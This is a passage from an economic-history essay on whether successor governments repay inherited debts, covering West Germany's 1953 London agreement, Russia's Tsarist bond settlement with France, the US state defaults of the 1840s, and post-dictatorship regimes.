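From 1953 the owner received $55 a year on the principal and $15 on the bonds for old interest. The total of $70 happens to equal the interest on the original bond. From 1958 the government also had to set aside $40 a year for each such bond to pay off the principal gradually.

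To an investor who wanted a return of 5.5 percent, the new main bond was worth $1,000 and the bonds for old interest about $350. Certificates for claims like the one to the deferred $400 traded in Frankfurt until the mid-1970s, usually at about 8 percent of face value, which would make this one worth $32. The package was therefore worth about $1,380, a haircut of 39 percent.

But the original contract also had a gold clause, which entitled the lender to dollars worth as much gold as those he had lent. The United States had since cut the dollar's gold value by about 40 percent. Enforcing the clause would have raised the claim to about $3,830 and the haircut to 64 percent. The negotiators ignored gold clauses in dollar loans, so each dollar of debt cost West Germany 4.2 marks instead of 7.11. Congress had set a precedent by canceling such clauses in American contracts in 1933. For gold-clause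 loans in other currencies, the negotiators generally based the loan's value on the dollar's. This protected Italian lenders, for example, whose currency had lost 98 percent of its value since 1930.

Individual creditors could refuse these terms, but only those who accepted them would receive anything under the agreement. West Germany also promised not to pay foreign-currency debts of the same kind to most creditors from countries that stayed out, which gave governments a reason to join.

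West Germany owed only interest for the first five years. It owed 567 million marks for 1953, when its trade surplus was 708 million. From 1958 it owed a fixed 765 million a year on public and private debts together, while exports soared and the surplus reached 18.4 billion by 1968. West Germany was protected because its payments were modest and fixed. The agreement's 38 articles contain no limit tied to exports, although Galofré-Vilà and colleagues write that it limited payments to 3 percent of export earnings. Such a limit would also be hard to reconcile with the Allies' refusal of an escape clause.

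The parties also put off the claims of countries that Germany had fought or occupied in the Second World War, until a "final settlement of the problem of reparation". So people who had lent to Germany in the 1920s got paid before most of the countries it had invaded. Foreign lenders also did better than German ones, because the currency reform of 1948 had wiped out the government's debt to its own citizens. Like the American Congress in 1790, West Germany treated foreign lenders much better than people who held money and government paper that a war had ruined.

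### Did the agreement cause the boom?

West Germany's economy grew by about 7.5 percent a year in the 1950s, the fastest rate in Europe, and some economists give the debt agreement much of the credit. In *The Economic Consequences of the 1953 London Debt Agreement* (2019), Galofré-Vilà and colleagues tried to measure its contribution using public accounts and the central bank's monthly reports. An earlier version of the paper appeared in 2016 (Galofré-Vilà, McKee and colleagues).

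One of their tests divides government spending from 1948 to 1962 into fourteen categories. Spending on four of them (health, education, housing and economic development) grew at about the same pace as spending on the other ten until 1952, then grew faster. In the 2016 version, the four categories' share of the budget rose by 1.65 percentage points relative to the others. The authors take this as a sign that debt relief left more money for social needs, and note that the finance minister had been holding back social reform until the debts were settled.

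The timing fits, but 1953 was also an election year in which Adenauer promised a large expansion of welfare. Defense was one of the ten other categories, and West Germany had no army until 1955, so the comparison group could not grow normally. The test shows that priorities changed around 1953, but it is weaker evidence that the agreement caused the change.

Another test estimates how West German spending and revenue would have developed without debt relief. No single country is similar enough to West Germany to serve as a comparison, so the test uses synthetic control, a method that combines several countries into one comparison. Suppose that before 1953 German spending stood at 100, country A's at 80 and country B's at 120. An equal mix of A and B matches Germany. If A then rises to 100 and B to 140, the mix rises to 120. If Germany has meanwhile reached 150, the estimated effect of debt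 relief is 30. The actual calculation draws on fifteen countries, including France, Italy, Japan and the United States, and weights them so that the mix resembles West Germany in exports, income per person, population and inflation.

Before the agreement, spending and revenue in West Germany moved in line with those of its synthetic twin. Afterwards, both grew much faster in West Germany. But the method attributes to debt relief everything that set the country apart after 1953, including its recovery of sovereignty, the arrival of refugees from the East and the delayed effects of earlier reforms. The rise in revenue is a reason for caution, because canceling a debt does not directly bring in taxes. The paper's suggested explanation is that relief spurred growth, which raised tax receipts and allowed tax cuts that spurred more growth, but a boom with other causes would produce the same pattern.

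Neither growth nor the mark's stability is strong evidence that the agreement had a large effect. The economy was already growing by 8 percent a year between 1950 and 1952, before the agreement, and the authors concede that they can't say precisely how much it contributed to growth. They also credit the agreement with steadying the mark, but by their own figures the exchange rate had settled near 4.2 marks to the dollar soon after 1950.

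The 2016 version also compares West German bond yields with American ones. The gap was between 3 and 3.3 percentage points before negotiations began. It was 3.14 points in June 1951, 2.51 in June 1952 and 1.83 in June 1953. Nearly half of this fall came before the conference had agreed on terms, and all of it came before the agreement took effect in September 1953. Investors may have been anticipating a deal, as they did when the debts covered by Hamilton's plan rose in price before he had published it. But West Germany also began to run large trade surpluses with its European neighbors in 1951, and by then Marshall aid and the currency reform had already strengthened its economy. Any of these would have made lenders more confident. The summary of the 2019 version no longer mentions borrowing costs and instead emphasizes that the agreement helped West Germany build up the dollar reserves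 it needed to make the mark freely convertible into other currencies. Abs had told Adenauer that the agreement was a precondition for convertibility.

West Germany had been paying nothing on the prewar loans, so the agreement raised its payments in 1953 rather than freeing up money. It saved money only compared with resuming payment on the original terms. To explain why a successor government settles, the relevant comparison is with continued default. By that measure, the agreement cost West Germany several hundred million marks a year, so it must have expected something in exchange.

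### What West Germany paid for

West Germany did not borrow heavily abroad right after the settlement. The 2016 version of the study estimates new foreign debt at 15 billion marks between 1953 and 1964, about as much as the agreement had canceled. But much of this consisted of German securities that foreigners bought from 1960 onward, and the 2019 version states that West Germany took on no significant foreign debts until the mark rose in value in 1961. Its growing trade surpluses left it with little need for foreign loans, and in the signaling model, a government with little need to borrow has a weak reason to pay its debts. But West Germany could not know in 1951 that its surpluses would last, and its companies needed ordinary trade credit in any case. Even so, its clearest gains were control over its own affairs and a smaller bill for postwar aid.

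West Germany's 1951 acknowledgment of the debts was only partly voluntary. The Allies held powers that any government would want back, and the United States put blunt pressure on the Bundestag in 1953. But the Germans had real influence over the terms, and some wanted to pay more. *Industriekurier*, a business newspaper, urged the government to accept the whole debt, including the share that could have been deferred until reunification, to protect the country's reputation.

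Payment became more voluntary once the occupation ended in 1955. West Germany paid on schedule and often early, and within about a decade it had reduced the debt to a sixth of the settled amount. By then repayment was easy because the country was running surpluses. These were straining its neighbors' finances, and the central bank saw early repayment as a way to ease the strain.

The order of events suggests what restored West Germany's credit. Recognizing the debts seems to have done little on its own, since the yield gap was still within its earlier range in June 1951, three months after Adenauer's note. Payment can't have caused the gap's later fall, because regular payments on the prewar bonds began only in April 1953. The remaining explanations are the prospect of a settlement the country could afford and its improving trade. Debt relief probably helped by making the promise to pay believable.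 Steady payments after 1953 may have sustained lenders' confidence, though lenders could also see that the United States backed the new state.

### The payments after 1990

West Germany owed the deferred interest only if Germany reunited. The negotiators thought it unfair to charge half a country for all of the old interest. The condition was also safe for creditors, since no one imagined that West Germany would turn down reunification to avoid the cost. The negotiators gave bondholders certificates instead of tradable bonds because they did not want newspapers quoting a market price for the odds of reunification, but investors traded the certificates anyway.

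Two days after Germany reunited in October 1990, its debt office announced that it would issue the promised bonds. The government had grounds to stall, because the agreement did not define reunification and Germany's former eastern provinces still belonged to other countries. It could also have asked for new consultations. But it had already bought many of the certificates, and only 240 million marks of debt remained, a trivial sum next to the cost of absorbing East Germany. Guinnane thinks the sum was not worth a quarrel with neighbors and allies. The new bonds ran for twenty years, and Germany made the last payment on October 3, 2010, 86 years after it took out the Dawes loan.

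## Russia and the Tsarist bonds, from repudiation in 1918 to the French settlement of 1997

In November 1996, Russia agreed to pay France $400 million over bonds that the Tsars' governments had sold before the revolution. The Soviet government had repudiated the bonds in 1918, and no court had since forced payment. Unlike West Germany, which accepted the Reich's debts while Allied troops were still in the country, Russia was not under occupation when it agreed to pay. French holders put their claims at about $30 billion, so they were getting roughly 1.3 cents on the dollar.

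### The debt and the decree

From the 1890s the French government helped Russia sell bonds in Paris, because it wanted closer relations with a future ally. In 1919 the French government asked holders of Russian securities to declare them, and 1.6 million people did. Oosterlinck's *Why Do Investors Still Hope?* (2004) cites estimates that these securities made up about 4.5 percent of French private wealth, and that France held 40 to 45 percent of Russia's sovereign debt.

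The most famous loan, in 1906, was for 2.25 billion francs at 5 percent interest over 50 years. The Tsar needed it to repay older debts and balance his budget after losing a war with Japan. According to *Russian loans never die* (Toussaint, 2017), the Petrograd Soviet, a revolutionary workers' council, had repudiated the loan in advance in December 1905. Toussaint, who campaigns against such debts, also writes that the Tsar's agent bribed French newspaper owners, so many savers may never have heard of the repudiation.

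During the First World War, France and Britain lent Russia the money to keep paying interest on its bonds. When the Bolsheviks took power and stopped paying, the French government paid the interest owed to its own citizens for a few months. A decree published on February 8, 1918, annulled all the Tsarist government's bonds, and France stopped these payments after the Bolsheviks made a separate peace with Germany in March.

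The Soviets soon made an exception for German bondholders. German troops had just overrun much of Ukraine and the Baltic region, and the peace treaty led the Soviets to recognize the bonds that Germans held. In August they agreed to send gold to pay for them. Other holders had to rely on their own governments. Japan bought back its citizens' bonds at no loss to them, and Italy exchanged Russian bonds for Italian ones at about half of face value. France let holders use some of their unpaid interest coupons to buy a new war loan, but otherwise left them with their bonds.

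### Why repudiated bonds kept their value

Oosterlinck collected the daily Paris price of the 1906 bond for 1918 and 1919. When rumors of repudiation spread in January 1918, the price fell from 56 percent of face value to 50.75 percent within days. The day after the repudiation decree, the price was 55 percent, and it lost less than 3 percent over the following week. In the next two years it never fell below 45 percent, and in October 1919 it reached 62.5 percent.

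At 55 percent of face value, the Russian bond was trading at slightly more than half of what it would have been worth if investors had been sure of every payment until 1956. French government bonds, which were safer, typically paid 3 percent and were trading at 61 to 65 percent of face value. Toussaint concludes from these prices that there was little difference between the two, but the Russian bond had promised 5 percent. Someone who paid 63 francs for a French bond received 3 francs a year, a return of 4.8 percent. At that rate of return, a Russian bond with certain payments would have been worth about 104.

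Bondholders thought several parties might pay. The Whites, who were fighting the Bolsheviks in the civil war, might win, and their leader in Siberia, Admiral Kolchak, announced in November 1918 that he would take on the debt. Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states might have to accept a share of it. The French government might also pay, since it had encouraged people to buy the bonds. After Mexico repudiated the debts of the emperor Maximilian in the 1860s, the French government had repaid its citizens about half of what they had invested.

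Suppose investors gave the Whites a one-in-three chance of winning and paying in full. Suppose they also gave France an even chance of paying half if the Whites lost. The bond would then have been worth a third of 104 plus a third of 52, or 52, even if nobody expected anything from the Bolsheviks.

The Whites lost and France did not pay. Economists call this a "peso problem", in which a price can reflect a real chance of a dramatic event and then look like a mistake because the event never happened. The price of 55 doesn't show that French investors were naive, or that they trusted the government that had repudiated the debt.

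Daily price movements give some idea of which hopes mattered most. The bond rose 8.7 percent on April 30, 1918, on rumors of a counter-revolution, and 8 percent over three days in October 1919, when a White army reached Orel on its way to Moscow. It fell almost 6 percent in three days that December after a revolt against Kolchak. Until the war with Germany ended, news from the French front moved the price even more, perhaps because a defeated France could not have afforded to compensate anyone.

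This evidence is rough because trading in Russian bonds nearly stopped for months at a time and news from Russia could take weeks to arrive. The price rose after the Bolsheviks executed the Tsar, probably because the French army was winning on the Western front that week. It fell 5 percent on the day Kolchak's army captured Perm, although a Bolshevik defeat should have raised it. *Hope Springs Eternal* (Oosterlinck and Landon-Lane, 2006) uses a statistical model to separate shocks to the whole French market from those specific to the repudiation, and links the repudiation shocks to hopes of a bailout, talks with the Soviets and the civil war.

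The war also prevented investors from buying bonds in one city to sell in another, so prices for the same loan could differ between Paris and London. In January 1918 the London price kept falling while the Paris price recovered. Prices differed because a bond's value depended partly on which government might rescue its holder.

### Soviet offers to pay

The Bolsheviks raised the possibility of payment several times, usually when they wanted peace or money. In December 1918 the diplomat Maxim Litvinov suggested economic concessions in exchange for a moratorium on Russia's war debts. In February 1919 Lenin told a French envoy that Russia could use its natural resources to repay bondholders. The foreign commissar offered to pay that November. But in March 1920 the trade commissar announced that the government had abolished the debt and would never discuss it.

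These statements quickly lost their effect on bond prices. The bond rose 3.2 percent in a week in March 1918, after an article in the writer Maxim Gorky's journal called for an end to the repudiation, and 9.2 percent in a week after the Soviet proposal that December. Later offers barely moved the price. Oosterlinck concludes that investors stopped believing the Soviets because no concrete action followed.

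The offers continued in the 1920s. At the Genoa conference of 1922, Soviet delegates were willing to acknowledge some of the prewar debt in return for new credits, but also demanded compensation for damage Allied troops had done in the civil war. When France recognized the Soviet Union in October 1924, it reserved its citizens' claims. In 1927 the Soviet ambassador in Paris, Christian Rakovsky, offered yearly payments on the prewar bonds if France supplied trade credits. The French government refused the credits and had him recalled that October. According to Vauplane's *«Remboursement» des emprunts Russes* (1998), the two countries came close to an agreement several times but completed none before 1996.

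Part of the difficulty was the order of payments. In the signaling model, the government pays first and borrows afterwards. Suppose instead that a government asks for a loan of $100 million and promises to pay $10 million a year on its old bonds. Ignoring interest, it could default at any time before the tenth payment and still have received more than it paid. Lenders learn almost nothing about its intentions from such an offer, because an unreliable government would make it too.

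The Soviets had reason to refuse to pay the old debts before receiving new loans. If they had paid first, French banks would have had no obligation to lend to them, and many in France hoped the Soviet government would fall. The Soviets also had other potential lenders. The legal scholar Odette Lienau argues that Western lenders were more willing to deal with them than is suggested by the usual account, in which they were shut out of credit.

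### What Britain got in 1986

The Soviet Union settled with British bondholders in July 1986. According to Vauplane, the agreement became possible when £45 million of imperial Russian money turned up in blocked accounts at Barings, a London bank. The Soviet Union dropped its claims for damage British troops did in the civil war, Britain dropped its citizens' claims, and the money at Barings went to the bondholders and to people who had lost property.

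British bondholders received about 50 percent of face value, which was a larger share than the French received but only 1.6 percent of what the British claims were worth by then. The Soviet government sacrificed little, since it gave up money it had been unable to use for almost 70 years. A 1968 agreement with Britain had cost it even less, because that agreement used gold that the Baltic states had deposited at the Bank of England before the Soviet Union annexed them. When the Baltic states regained their independence in 1991, Britain had to give them back the same amount of gold.

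France had no such deposits to draw on. Any payment to French holders would have to come out of the Russian budget.

### The bargain with France

Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, promised President François Mitterrand in 1990 that the bonds would be repaid. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, made a similar promise in a 1992 treaty of friendship with France, but by 1996 French holders had still received nothing.

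In November 1996 Russia was about to sell what newspapers described as its first international bonds since the revolution. While Deputy Prime Minister Alexander Livshits was in London to promote the sale, French holders of tsarist bonds took out advertisements in the *Financial Times* warning that Russia had not honored the 1992 agreement. They also complained to the credit rating agencies, according to *French step up campaign over tsarist bonds* (Rodgers, 1996). Livshits told reporters that Russia wanted "to look respectable" from the outset and cared a great deal about the cost of borrowing, but his aides said the old bonds were a matter between the French holders and their own government.

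The campaign kept the new bonds from trading in France, but Russia quickly sold the whole $1 billion issue in other markets, as RFE/RL's *Russia* (1996) reported on November 26. That same day, Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin was in Paris, where the French and Russian finance ministers signed a memorandum settling the old claims. Chernomyrdin told reporters that paying one's debts was "a matter of honour," according to Dejevsky (1996), in *France closes golden deal on Tsarist bonds*. He promised that Russia would pay all its predecessors' debts.

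The full agreement followed on May 27, 1997. Russia would pay $400 million in eight half-yearly installments of $50 million. Discounted at 10 percent a year, the payments were worth about $340 million when Russia made the first one. In return, France dropped all claims on Russia from before May 9, 1945, the end of the war in Europe, and agreed to stop supporting its citizens' claims.

Russia gave up several claims of its own, according to The Moscow Times' *France Moves to Settle Tsarist Debts*. It had wanted compensation for France's part in the intervention of 1918–22. It had also wanted the gold that the Bolsheviks gave Germany under the 1918 peace treaty, which Germany later had to hand over to France, and the imperial gold that the Whites had sent to France. The value of these claims is unclear because France had never accepted any of them.

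Article 7 of the agreement stated that the payment did not confirm the legal validity of any claim. Vauplane reads this as protecting France against the Russian claims, but the wording covers French claims too. Russia could therefore pay bondholders without admitting that it owed them anything. The commission that France appointed to distribute the money, however, thought Russia had in a sense acknowledged responsibility for the Tsarist loans. Chernomyrdin's remarks about honor support that view more than the agreement he negotiated does.

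In February 1997, the French government explained why it had accepted so little, in an answer printed in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 47210*. It said that Russia would not go higher, that Russia's budget was in serious trouble, and that a few more years of talks would probably have gained nothing. France also had interests beyond the bonds. Prime Minister Alain Juppé said he wanted Russia in the Paris Club, an informal group of creditor governments, and the meeting that produced the memorandum also produced agreements on space exploration and double taxation. In Bulow and Rogoff's bargaining model, a creditor government that wants a wider deal gets less money for its bondholders.

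### Dividing the money in France

The French government had to decide who should share the $400 million. It counted claims between July 1998 and January 1999, and officials had to identify more than 4,000 kinds of security. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 29791*, 315,219 people declared about 9 million securities.

The commission valued eligible claims at about 125 billion modern francs, excluding interest since the revolution. Russia paid about 2.5 billion francs, or 2 percent of that amount. Holders claimed $30 billion including interest, so the payment was only 1.3 percent of their figure. If everyone had received the same percentage, the owner of one 500-franc bond would have received 200 modern francs, and the largest holder, who had 64,000 securities, would have received at least 12.8 million.

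Many of the large holders had bought their bonds cheaply, long after the repudiation, so France faced the question that had divided Hamilton and Madison in 1790. Some people wanted to pay only the heirs of the original owners. The Commission du suivi du mémorandum rejected this in *Emprunts russes* because hardly anyone could prove that a grandparent had owned a particular bond in 1918, and the French state had not kept the registers from its 1919 count. The state had also allowed the bonds to trade on the stock exchange until the day before the memorandum, and paying only heirs would have treated almost eighty years of sales as void.

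The commission proposed a compromise in which each holder would receive the same modest sum plus an amount proportional to the claim, up to a ceiling that would not affect at least 95 percent of holders. It conceded that treating identical bonds differently was legally risky. But it argued that the payment was symbolic, because it was so small compared with the debt, and that it should mainly benefit families that had kept their bonds. Parliament set the rules in December 1999 on the basis of the commission's recommendations.

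### Holders who still claim payment

Officials marked the bonds to show that the owners had received compensation, then returned them. The French government has maintained that its agreement ended the dispute between the two states but left individuals free to pursue Russia themselves, although it will not help them do so. One bondholders' association has since petitioned the European Parliament to make rating agencies count the Tsarist default against Russia.

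The largest current claim is a lawsuit that the American investment fund Noble Capital RSD filed against Russia in June 2025, in a federal court in Washington, over $25 million of bonds from 1916. The fund wants more than $225 billion and has asked for Russian state assets that the United States froze after the invasion of Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Investment Fund Sues Russia Over $225Bln in Unpaid Tsarist-Era Debts* (2026). At almost 9 percent a year, $25 million would grow to that sum in 109 years.

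Russia's lawyer said in January 2026 that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had ever accepted responsibility for these bonds (Fakti, 2026). On January 28 Russia asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Kancelaria Skarbiec's *Frozen Russian Assets as a Vulture Fund Target*. The fund's chances look poor, because in September 2025 a judge in the same court ruled that China was immune from a suit by an affiliated company (Ali (2025), in *Noble Capital LLC v. People's Republic of China*). That suit concerned bonds issued between 1898 and 1913 by China's last imperial dynasty and its immediate successor.

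### Did the payment show that Russia was reliable?

One reading of the French settlement, based on the signaling model, is that a new government with no record of its own wanted to borrow abroad for many years, so it paid on a debt that its Communist predecessors had refused to pay. Livshits's remarks about respectability support this reading, as does the fact that the settlement came within days of the first bond sale.

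But the new bonds had already sold out. Investors outside France had lent Russia $1 billion while the Tsarist debt was still unpaid. They may have expected a settlement, since Livshits had said in late October that a "symbolic gesture" was close. But they lent without waiting for it, and they can't have learned much from such a small payment, spread over four years.

In the signaling model, a payment proves reliability only if an unreliable government would refuse to match it. A government that values money next year at only 30 percent of money this year would pay up to $3 billion now for a reputation that let it borrow $10 billion next year and default. Russia could hope to borrow on that scale and paid France $400 million, so a reckless government could have afforded the same payment. Lenders needed to know whether this government would repay them. A defender of the model could argue that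 any payment set it apart from the Soviets, who had refused France even small sums for decades, but lenders already knew that the Communists had gone.

The benefits tied to the settlement explain its details better. French governments had banned new Russian securities from the French market since the First World War, and they insisted on a settlement before lifting the ban. Article 6 of the agreement ended the ban within fifteen days of the agreement taking effect, although each new issue still needed the finance minister's approval. Russia also wanted to join the Paris Club as a creditor, because developing countries owed it billions of dollars from Soviet times and membership would help it collect. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia, France Agree on Tsarist Debt Settlement* described the French dispute as the last obstacle to membership, and Russia joined in September 1997.

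These benefits could easily have been worth the price. Russia would have recovered what it paid France by collecting one extra cent on the dollar on $40 billion of the debt that developing countries owed it. If access to French investors had also cut the interest on $10 billion of new bonds by a quarter of a percentage point, Russia would have saved another $25 million a year.

Russia's choice of whom to pay supports the same conclusion. It paid French nationals, and France had the market and the influence over membership that Russia wanted. At the start of 1998, Belgian and Swiss holders still had no settlement, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 6824*. A government that wanted to show lenders everywhere that it honored old bonds would have had little reason to leave them out.

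### The default of August 1998

In August 1998, twenty-one months after Chernomyrdin promised to pay all of Russia's inherited debts, Russia defaulted on its short-term domestic bonds. It had sold these bonds, many of them to foreigners, to help cover its budget deficits. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Paris Club Debt and U.S. Interests* reports that the bonds lost about 90 percent of their value and that Western markets effectively closed to Russia.

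This default doesn't prove that the government was dishonest in 1996. The ruble had collapsed, and paying all the foreign debt due in 1999 would have taken more than 80 percent of planned federal tax revenue, so even a patient government might have defaulted. But anyone who bought Russian bonds because of the French settlement would have learned that Russia's willingness to pay $100 million a year was weak evidence of what it would do when $17.3 billion fell due.

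After its 1998 default, Russia favored the kind of creditor it expected to need again, as the American Congress had in 1790. It kept paying the foreign debts it had contracted itself, including its new international bonds. But it stopped servicing much of the nearly $100 billion of Soviet debt it had taken on in 1991 in exchange for all the Soviet Union's foreign assets. It also finished making its small payments to France for the Tsar's bonds, at least half of which fell due after the default, while it withheld billions on loans from the 1980s.

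The holders of Soviet debt had more leverage than the Tsar's creditors, and they soon used it. In January 2001 Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov announced that Russia would pay only $1.6 billion of the $3.6 billion it owed that year on Soviet debts to Paris Club governments. The economy was recovering, and creditors did not believe Russia was unable to pay. Germany said Russia's full membership of the G-8 group of leading economies depended on payment. Sweden, which held the presidency of the European Union, said its support for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization did too. The International Monetary Fund withheld a new program, and Standard & Poor's refused to consider raising Russia's credit rating. President Vladimir Putin overruled Kasyanov, and parliament found the money.

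## Other successors that paid, and some that refused

The American and West German settlements are famous partly because both countries paid and then prospered. Their recovery is evidence for paying only if governments that refused did worse, because a new government often brings peace, new taxes and faster growth, which also reassure lenders. Suppose twenty new governments inherit bad debts, ten of them pay, and eight of those ten can borrow cheaply five years later. If eight of the ten that refused can also borrow cheaply by then, paying made no difference. If only two of them can, paying may have helped, or the governments that paid may have been richer from the start.

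The comparison should also include governments that paid and gained little, such as Costa Rica in 1885 and the Latin American states that settled in the 1940s and 1950s.

It is also hard to say who counts as a refuser. A government that holds out for decades and then settles, as Russia did, is counted as a payer, so the remaining refusers tend to be the most stubborn and isolated governments. Gill's *Review essay* criticizes research that sorts governments into those that defaulted and those that did not, because default ranges from an agreed delay to outright repudiation, and creditors' reactions vary even among repudiations.

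### American states that defaulted in the 1840s

In the 1820s and 1830s American states borrowed heavily to build canals and railroads and to set up banks, and British investors bought many of the bonds. Land values started falling in 1839, and between 1841 and 1843 eight states and the territory of Florida stopped paying. These cases are useful here because creditors could do almost nothing to the states, though the states were not successors in the strict sense, since elections changed only their leaders.

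The Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution kept creditors from suing a state without its consent. A trade embargo against Pennsylvania would have failed because its goods could travel through New York, which never defaulted. The British government would not help either. When bondholders asked the foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, to pass on a petition to Mississippi, he answered that people who buy foreign securities "do so at their own risk". Cole and colleagues argue that if only penalties made governments pay, none of these states would have paid anything.

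Most of them paid something. The debts and dates in this table come from Wallis, Sylla and Grinath (2004), in *Sovereign Debt and Repudiation*.

| Borrower | Debt in 1841 | Stopped paying | What it did later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pennsylvania | $33.3 million | 1842 | Resumed in 1845 and gave holders new bonds for the missed interest |
| Louisiana | $24.0 million | 1843 | Resumed on part in 1844, but never paid interest on $21 million of bank bonds |
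| Maryland | $15.2 million | 1842 | Resumed in 1848 |
| Illinois | $13.5 million | 1842 | Resumed in 1846 and finished settling in the 1850s |
| Indiana | $12.8 million | 1841 | Resumed by 1848 |
| Mississippi | $7.0 million | 1841 | Repudiated in 1842 |
| Michigan | $5.6 million | 1841 | Resumed in 1846, but refused $2.3 million of bonds |
| Florida | $4.0 million | 1841 | Repudiated in 1842 |
| Arkansas | $2.7 million | 1841 | Resumed in 1869, then repudiated much of the debt |

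Cole and colleagues count seven of the nine as having settled, all except Mississippi and Florida. That count slightly overstates repayment, because Louisiana, Michigan and Arkansas each refused part of what they owed. Excluding Arkansas, the refusals came to about $34 million of the $118 million in the table, or 29 percent. Most of that was Louisiana's, though its bondholders could pursue the plantations that secured the bank bonds. English (1996), in *Understanding the Costs of Sovereign Default*, concludes that most states eventually repaid in full. If "most states" refers only to the defaulters, that conclusion is hard to reconcile with the table.

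The states wanted to borrow again. In 1846 the London *Times* predicted that they would pay to restore their "forfeited respectability", and a few months later it wrote that the people of Indiana would one day be "rich enough to buy a character". English found that states that repaid could borrow more in the years before the Civil War, while most of those that refused could not. By mid-1849 Pennsylvania's bonds sold in London for 80. Cole and colleagues put the price a decade earlier at 33, but that figure probably dates from the years of default, since the state was still paying in 1839.

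Pennsylvania's new taxes must account for some of that rise. The state had defaulted largely because its politicians would not tax land and buildings. Once they did, revenue from the tax grew from $480,000 in 1842 to $1.3 million in 1845, and the state resumed payments that year. Lenders were now dealing with a state that was more willing to pay and had much more money to pay with.

The states that refused to pay also differed from the others before they chose. Wallis and colleagues found that every repudiation involved bonds that a state had handed to a bank. A canal raised the value of all the land along its route, but the southern land banks lent mainly to the planters who owned their shares. Arkansas's Real Estate Bank had 284 stockholders. In 1842 they owed the bank $1.5 million, while everyone else owed it $424,000. When such a bank failed, the state could pay the bondholders only by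 taxing ordinary people to cover the planters' loans. Florida's governor asked what right "a few hundred stockholders" had to load the whole people with debt.

Mississippi gave legal reasons for refusing. Its legislature had passed the final terms of the loan only once, though the state constitution required it to do so twice, and the bank had sold the bonds below face value. Wallis and colleagues call these technicalities and calculate that the state's property tax alone could have covered the interest on the $5 million of bonds in dispute. They think Mississippi more likely refused because it felt the bank had robbed it. If states with failed banks and angry taxpayers later had trouble borrowing, their refusal to pay may have been only part of the cause.

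Michigan and Indiana make a closer comparison. Both had sold bonds on credit to the Morris Canal and Banking Company, which defaulted before it had paid for them. Michigan refused to honor the bonds it had not been paid for. Indiana had the same grievance but eventually settled. Lenders do not seem to have punished every refusal. *Sovereign States Default, Repudiate; Sun Still Rises* (Klein, 2011) quotes English's finding that two states that repudiated part of their debt regained access to lenders after servicing the rest for a time. The passage does not name the states, but they were probably Michigan and Louisiana, since Arkansas paid nothing until after the Civil War.

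At the height of the crisis, lenders distinguished less between governments that had defaulted and those that hadn't. The federal government had never defaulted on the bonds it issued under Hamilton's plan, but when it tried to sell new bonds in London in 1842, it found no buyers. By 1849, after six states had settled, federal bonds sold above face value. A defaulter's settlement may therefore benefit neighboring borrowers without their paying for it.

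Minnesota defaulted later and took longer to settle. It borrowed for railroads in 1858, the railroads failed to pay the interest in 1859, and in 1860 the voters amended the state constitution to forbid any payment without their approval. After the Civil War, either the voters or the bondholders rejected each proposed settlement. In 1881 the state's supreme court struck down the amendment, and the governor and legislature agreed to pay 50 cents on the dollar for the debt and its accumulated interest. At 7 percent simple interest, a $1,000 bond would have grown to a claim of $2,540 by then, so its holder would have received $1,270 after waiting 22 years.

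Minnesota sold new bonds within a year. Cole and colleagues call the settlement "lukewarm evidence" of the people's character. Even that may be too generous, because the politicians could settle only after a court had taken the decision away from the voters. The new lenders may have cared less about Minnesota's honesty than about removing a rival claim on its taxes.

*Default, Borrowing Costs, and Fiscal Constitutions* reports that every former Confederate state defaulted after the Civil War and that these states repudiated much of their debt.

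### Governments that replaced dictators

Few governments that overthrew a dictator have refused to honor the old debts, though they have a better excuse than Mississippi did and can argue that refusing shows nothing about how they will treat their own lenders. *Recensione del Volume*, Missale's review of Odette Lienau's book on debt and regime change, finds only three principled repudiations over the last century, by Soviet Russia, Communist China and Cuba. The governments that followed Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines and the Shah in Iran acknowledged the old debts.

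The Sandinistas, left-wing revolutionaries who overthrew the Somoza dictatorship in Nicaragua in 1979, inherited a foreign debt of about $1.6 billion. They renegotiated it instead of repudiating it. In Missale's account, this was probably because they had seen how much Cuba suffered from isolation after its revolution. In 1980 their bank creditors agreed to spread the payments over a longer period. But Nicaragua was soon at war with US-backed rebels, and by the mid-1980s it had fallen behind on its payments. Acknowledging the debt gave it more time to pay but no lasting access to credit.

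Governments also learn from refusals that go unpunished. Gill describes how Britain became more willing to stop paying its First World War debts to the United States after France defaulted on its own war debts in 1932 and suffered little for it.

Lenders to South Africa's apartheid government must have known what kind of government it was, since it denied the vote to the black majority. In the mid-1960s the United Nations asked the World Bank to stop lending to it, and the Bank refused. Nelson Mandela's government nevertheless took on the old debts in 1994, and that December it sold $750 million of bonds abroad. This fits the reputation theories. However, the state owed most of its debt at home, much of it to its own employees' pension fund, so repudiating all of it would have hurt people the new government had to look after. Foreign investors were also eager to return after years of sanctions,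 and nobody can say how they would have treated a South Africa that refused only the foreign loans.

The American government, which was occupying Iraq, argued in 2003 that the country's new rulers were not responsible for Saddam Hussein's debts. Iraq wanted to settle the old claims while it rebuilt, and it acknowledged them in exchange for a haircut of almost 90 percent. On a debt of $130 billion, that would leave about $13 billion to pay, so outright repudiation could have saved at most that much more. Missale thinks Iraq probably did better than if it had repudiated selected debts. The argument that it owed nothing may still have helped by persuading creditors to accept so little.

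Governments that repudiated all their debts did worse, but they had usually done much more than refuse to pay. Cuba's revolutionary government also seized foreign businesses and allied itself with the Soviet Union. Missale concedes that politics did more than financial markets to isolate the three repudiators. Their hardship frightened the Sandinistas, but it doesn't show how much an otherwise friendly government would suffer for refusing to repay a dictator's loans.

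Syria and Venezuela have faced the choice more recently. Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad of Syria in December 2024. In May 2025 the World Bank announced that Saudi Arabia and Qatar had cleared the $15.5 million that Syria owed to its fund for poor countries, which made Syria eligible for new grants. A month later the Bank approved $146 million for the electricity grid, more than nine times the debt. Lenders learned little about the new government's character, because other states had paid the debt and the new money came from the creditor that was repaid. Syria had far less reason to pay Iran, which had lent heavily to Assad and helped him fight the rebels.

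Venezuela's interim government has acknowledged the debt it inherited, but as of early December 2026 it had only promised its creditors a deal. Its leader, Delcy Rodríguez, was Nicolás Maduro's vice president, so she is in a weak position to argue that his loans do not bind the country.

### The case for refusing odious debts

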